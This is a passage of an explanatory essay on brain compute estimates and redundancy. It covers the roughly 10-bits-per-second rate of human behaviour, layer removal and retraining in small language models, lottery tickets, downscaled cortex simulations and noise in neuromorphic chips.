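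If the brain needed only a hundredth of the assumed computation, a lifetime of learning would take 10²² operations, and the gap to the projected GPT-6 would widen from five orders of magnitude to seven. But the estimated 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improving on the brain may already include some of this saving, so adding a separate discount for redundancy could count it twice. The estimate is also too rough for a factor of 100 to change it much. Davidson and colleagues present it as a research note in which they have limited confidence, and the top of their range is 100 million times the bottom.

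### Ten bits per second of behaviour

The strongest-sounding argument for spare capacity is that human behaviour is slow. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people take in or act on information at only about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, types two words per second, at five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

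Tasks that require no fast movement give similar rates. One champion inspected a scrambled Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. Specifying how a cube is scrambled takes 65 bits, so the champion took in 11.8 bits per second. Memorising the order of a deck of cards reached 17.7 bits per second. The highest rates in the survey were 30 to 50 bits per second for recognising objects and 28 to 45 for reading.

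The senses deliver far more information than the roughly 10 bits per second that a whole person transmits. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of one cone, a light-sensitive cell used in daylight vision, at about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion for the six million cones in one eye. The optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits per second, and a single cortical neuron can transmit about 10. Zheng and Meister argue that the periphery of the nervous system needs many neurons to process sights and movements in parallel, but that no good explanation exists for the billions of neurons deeper in the brain.

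Zheng and Meister answer several objections. One is that people feel they see a whole scene in detail. They reply that vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze and that people can recall little of what they did not attend to. Another objection is that the brain absorbs a great deal unconsciously. In response, they cite an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only near-vertical stripes, which partly reorganised their visual cortex. Learning that orientations fell within a 40-degree range, rather than 180 degrees, provides only about two bits of information.

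Most published responses have been about the size of the bottleneck. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics, a brain implant company, accepts that the bottleneck exists and estimates it at less than 50 bits per second. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that Zheng herself was not convinced until she found similarly small numbers for almost every behaviour she examined.

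The figure covers only the information that matters for the chosen task. Zheng and Meister treat the exact force and timing of each keystroke as noise, and they leave out the typist's blinks and yawns. This is reasonable for measuring typing, but a typist's brain also controls many muscles, keeps the body upright and moves the eyes. A robot would have to do similar work, even if the measurement left it out.

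A low rate of output is also weak evidence about how much computation produced it. A chess player who chooses one of 32 legal moves produces five bits, whether the choice took a second or an hour. Carlsmith cites a more extreme case, a number of about 800 bits that took roughly 900 years of processor time to factor. Meister acknowledged such cases in his conversation with Carlsmith but saw no evidence that human tasks are like factoring.

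The brain has to process most of the sensory information it receives but doesn't use before discarding it, because finding the relevant ten bits is itself a hard computation. Dividing an estimate of the brain's computing power by the ratio of sensory input to the information behaviour uses would therefore give an implausible result. Zheng and Meister estimate that ratio at about 10⁸, which would reduce 10¹⁵ operations per second to 10 million. A language model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about two billion operations to produce one token, typically a short word or part of one. At 10 million operations per second, one token would take more than three minutes.

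### Removing parts of trained artificial networks

Researchers can test redundancy directly in artificial networks, in a way that would be impossible in an animal. They can delete a chosen part, measure many abilities, retrain what remains and repeat with a different part. Large language models are stacks of similar layers, and in much recent work researchers remove whole layers to make the models smaller and faster.

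Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed 12.5% to 25% of the blocks from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, choosing the blocks that changed the signals passing through them least. The table shows the results for one model, Llama-3.2-1B, after removing two of its 16 blocks. Guessing alone would score above zero on the safety and knowledge tests, so the last column subtracts the score expected from chance.

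| Ability | Share of original score kept | Share kept after correcting for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a software function correctly | 0% | 0% |
| Producing structured data | 6% | 6% |
| Solving maths problems | 7% | 7% |
| Following instructions | 43% | 43% |
| Refusing unsafe requests and answering safe ones | 75% | 39% |
| Answering knowledge questions | 76% | −5% |

All four models lost nearly all their ability to call functions and solve maths problems, keeping at most 7% of their original scores. The damage to other abilities varied. Removing only one block did less harm to Llama, which kept at least 75% of its original score on every ability except maths. But another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, kept at most 1% of its scores in maths and function calling after losing four of its 28 blocks.

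Someone who looked only at uncorrected knowledge scores would have concluded that the two blocks removed from Llama were largely redundant. Dhoka and colleagues note that most earlier studies of layer removal tested multiple-choice accuracy or text prediction, usually in models with at least seven billion parameters. Experiments on V1 that decode only orientation have the same weakness.

A short period of retraining restored much of what was lost. Llama's scores averaged about 35% of their original values after the cut, without correction for chance, and about 83% after retraining on one million tokens. Maths recovered slowly, and in three of the four models a longer run of 4.48 million tokens restored significantly more of it than shorter runs with a carefully planned data mix. Only one of these differences remained significant when the analysis allowed for variation between training runs.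 The retraining data resembled the tests, so untested abilities may have recovered less.

The drop in performance immediately after blocks are removed shows how much the rest of the network relied on them. Retraining the smaller network then tests whether it can learn to perform the same task without them, which is more relevant to building an artificial system.

Which layers are best to remove also depends on how the network is repaired. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of layer groups, about 53,000 pruned models, with and without a simple linear replacement for the missing layers. It was best to remove layers from separate places without this repair, but a continuous block with it. Methods that chose layers without considering the repair missed the best repaired result by up to 189%. Kafashan and colleagues found something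 similar in V1, where a neuron's contribution depended on which others were already in the group.

Retraining repairs less of the damage when more of a network is removed. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) describes removing 25% or 50% of Llama-3-8B's layers and then retraining the model on each of eight tasks. At 25%, a careful method of choosing which layers to remove did about as well after retraining as one that takes little computation. At 50%, the careful method did consistently better, so retraining could no longer make up for a poor choice of layers.

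These results cannot be used to estimate how much redundancy reduces the computing power needed to match a brain. A layer is a stage of processing, so removing one is more like removing a step from a calculation than removing one of several copies of a neuron. The results do show that a network can depend on parts that seem unnecessary on some tests, and that retraining can recover some of the performance lost when parts are removed.

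### Why a smaller network can be harder to train

If a trained network can lose most of its connections without harm, a smaller network might be enough from the start. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin tested this with small networks that classify images. They trained a network, removed its weakest connections and trained the remaining ones again. When they first reset the remaining connections to their values from before any training, a network with 10% to 20% of the original connections, or fewer, learned as well as the full one. When they used new random values instead, the reduced network learned more slowly and ended up less accurate.

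According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network succeeds because it contains so many possible small networks that some start in a favourable state by luck. Suppose a task needs five different features, and each unit has a 5% chance of developing into any particular one of them. A network with exactly five units would need one of each, which happens about once in 27,000 attempts. A network with 100 units would develop all five 97% of the time. An engineer could then keep one unit for each feature and delete the other 95, but only because the large network had already developed the features. Training in real networks can steer units towards missing features, so a small network's odds are better than this.

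Large networks also give training more ways to reduce errors. A small network may get stuck in a state where every slight adjustment makes it worse, whereas a larger one is more likely to have another connection that training can usefully change. But small networks are not always harder to train. Zhuang Liu and colleagues reported in 2019 that when pruning removes whole units, training the smaller network from new random values often works just as well.

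Adam Marblestone, a scientist at Google DeepMind, suggested to Carlsmith that the brain might have so many neurons and synapses because they make it more likely to find a solution while it learns. If so, redundancy could lower the estimate of the computing power needed to run a trained system, but not to train one. A system that had to keep learning throughout its life, as people do, might need the extra units permanently. An artificial system could do without some of them by copying what a larger system had already learned, which a newborn brain cannot do.

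### Smaller models of the cortex

Neuroscientists who simulate the cortex often reduce the number of neurons to save computing power. But the neurons influence one another, so a smaller network behaves differently unless other properties change to compensate.

Suppose each neuron in a model receives 1,000 inputs and a modeller keeps only 100. If the modeller makes each remaining input ten times as strong, the average total input stays the same but its variance becomes ten times as large. Making them only about 3.2 times as strong preserves the variance but reduces the average to 32% of its original value. The modeller can then add a constant input to restore the average, and the neurons will fire at about the right rates. But they now influence one another less, which changes their noise correlations.

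In 2015 Sacha van Albada, Moritz Helias and Markus Diesmann analysed when a smaller network can preserve both the firing rates and the average correlations of a larger one. The modeller can strengthen the connections and offset the extra variance by making the input from outside the network steadier. This works only until the outside input has no variability left to remove, which limits how far the network can shrink.

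A simulation that keeps all 1,000 inputs per neuron but has fewer neurons could exaggerate redundancy in the cortex, because its neurons share more of their inputs and therefore much more of their noise. Two neurons that each draw 1,000 inputs at random from 10,000 others share 100 of them on average. If only 2,000 neurons remain, they share 500.

Smaller networks may also have fewer dimensions. By Dahmen and colleagues' formula, a network with a tenth of the neurons and equally strong recurrence would have a tenth of the dimensions, even if its neurons fired at realistic rates. These limits apply to models meant to preserve cortical activity. A system that only has to perform the same tasks need not preserve the cortex's correlations or firing rates.

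### Population codes in neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips contain electronic neurons that communicate by spikes, so their designers have to decide how much redundancy to include. Panzeri, Janotte and colleagues explain in *Constraints on the design of neuromorphic circuits* (2022) that the best amount depends on the chip's purpose. If a chip mainly has to encode information, its neurons should usually have weak noise correlations. Designers can reduce correlations by giving the neurons different inputs or by adding inhibitory connections between them.

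A chip that sends signals into a brain may need to make those signals more strongly correlated. Correlated activity can have more influence on the neurons that receive it, as in the mouse experiments of Valente and colleagues, so a correlated signal may be more useful to the animal even if it carries less information. Panzeri and colleagues recommend matching the correlations that help readout in the target area, then measuring how much of the transmitted information the user can act on and adjusting the correlations accordingly.

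Differences like those between neurons can also be useful in hardware. Small manufacturing variations make nominally identical analogue circuits behave differently, and varied tuning makes shared noise less likely to look like a change in the signal. Digital chips do not vary in this way, so their designers have to add the differences, which adds some complexity.

Noise shared by many electronic neurons could limit information in the same way as shared noise in the cortex. A fluctuating supply voltage, for example, might change the output of thousands of neurons at once, and if this resembled the effect of a change in the input, adding more neurons would not remove it. The advantage that Carlsmith and Meister attribute to silicon therefore depends on the hardware. Conventional digital chips suppress such noise at every step, while analogue neuromorphic chips may need some of the same redundancy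 as a brain.
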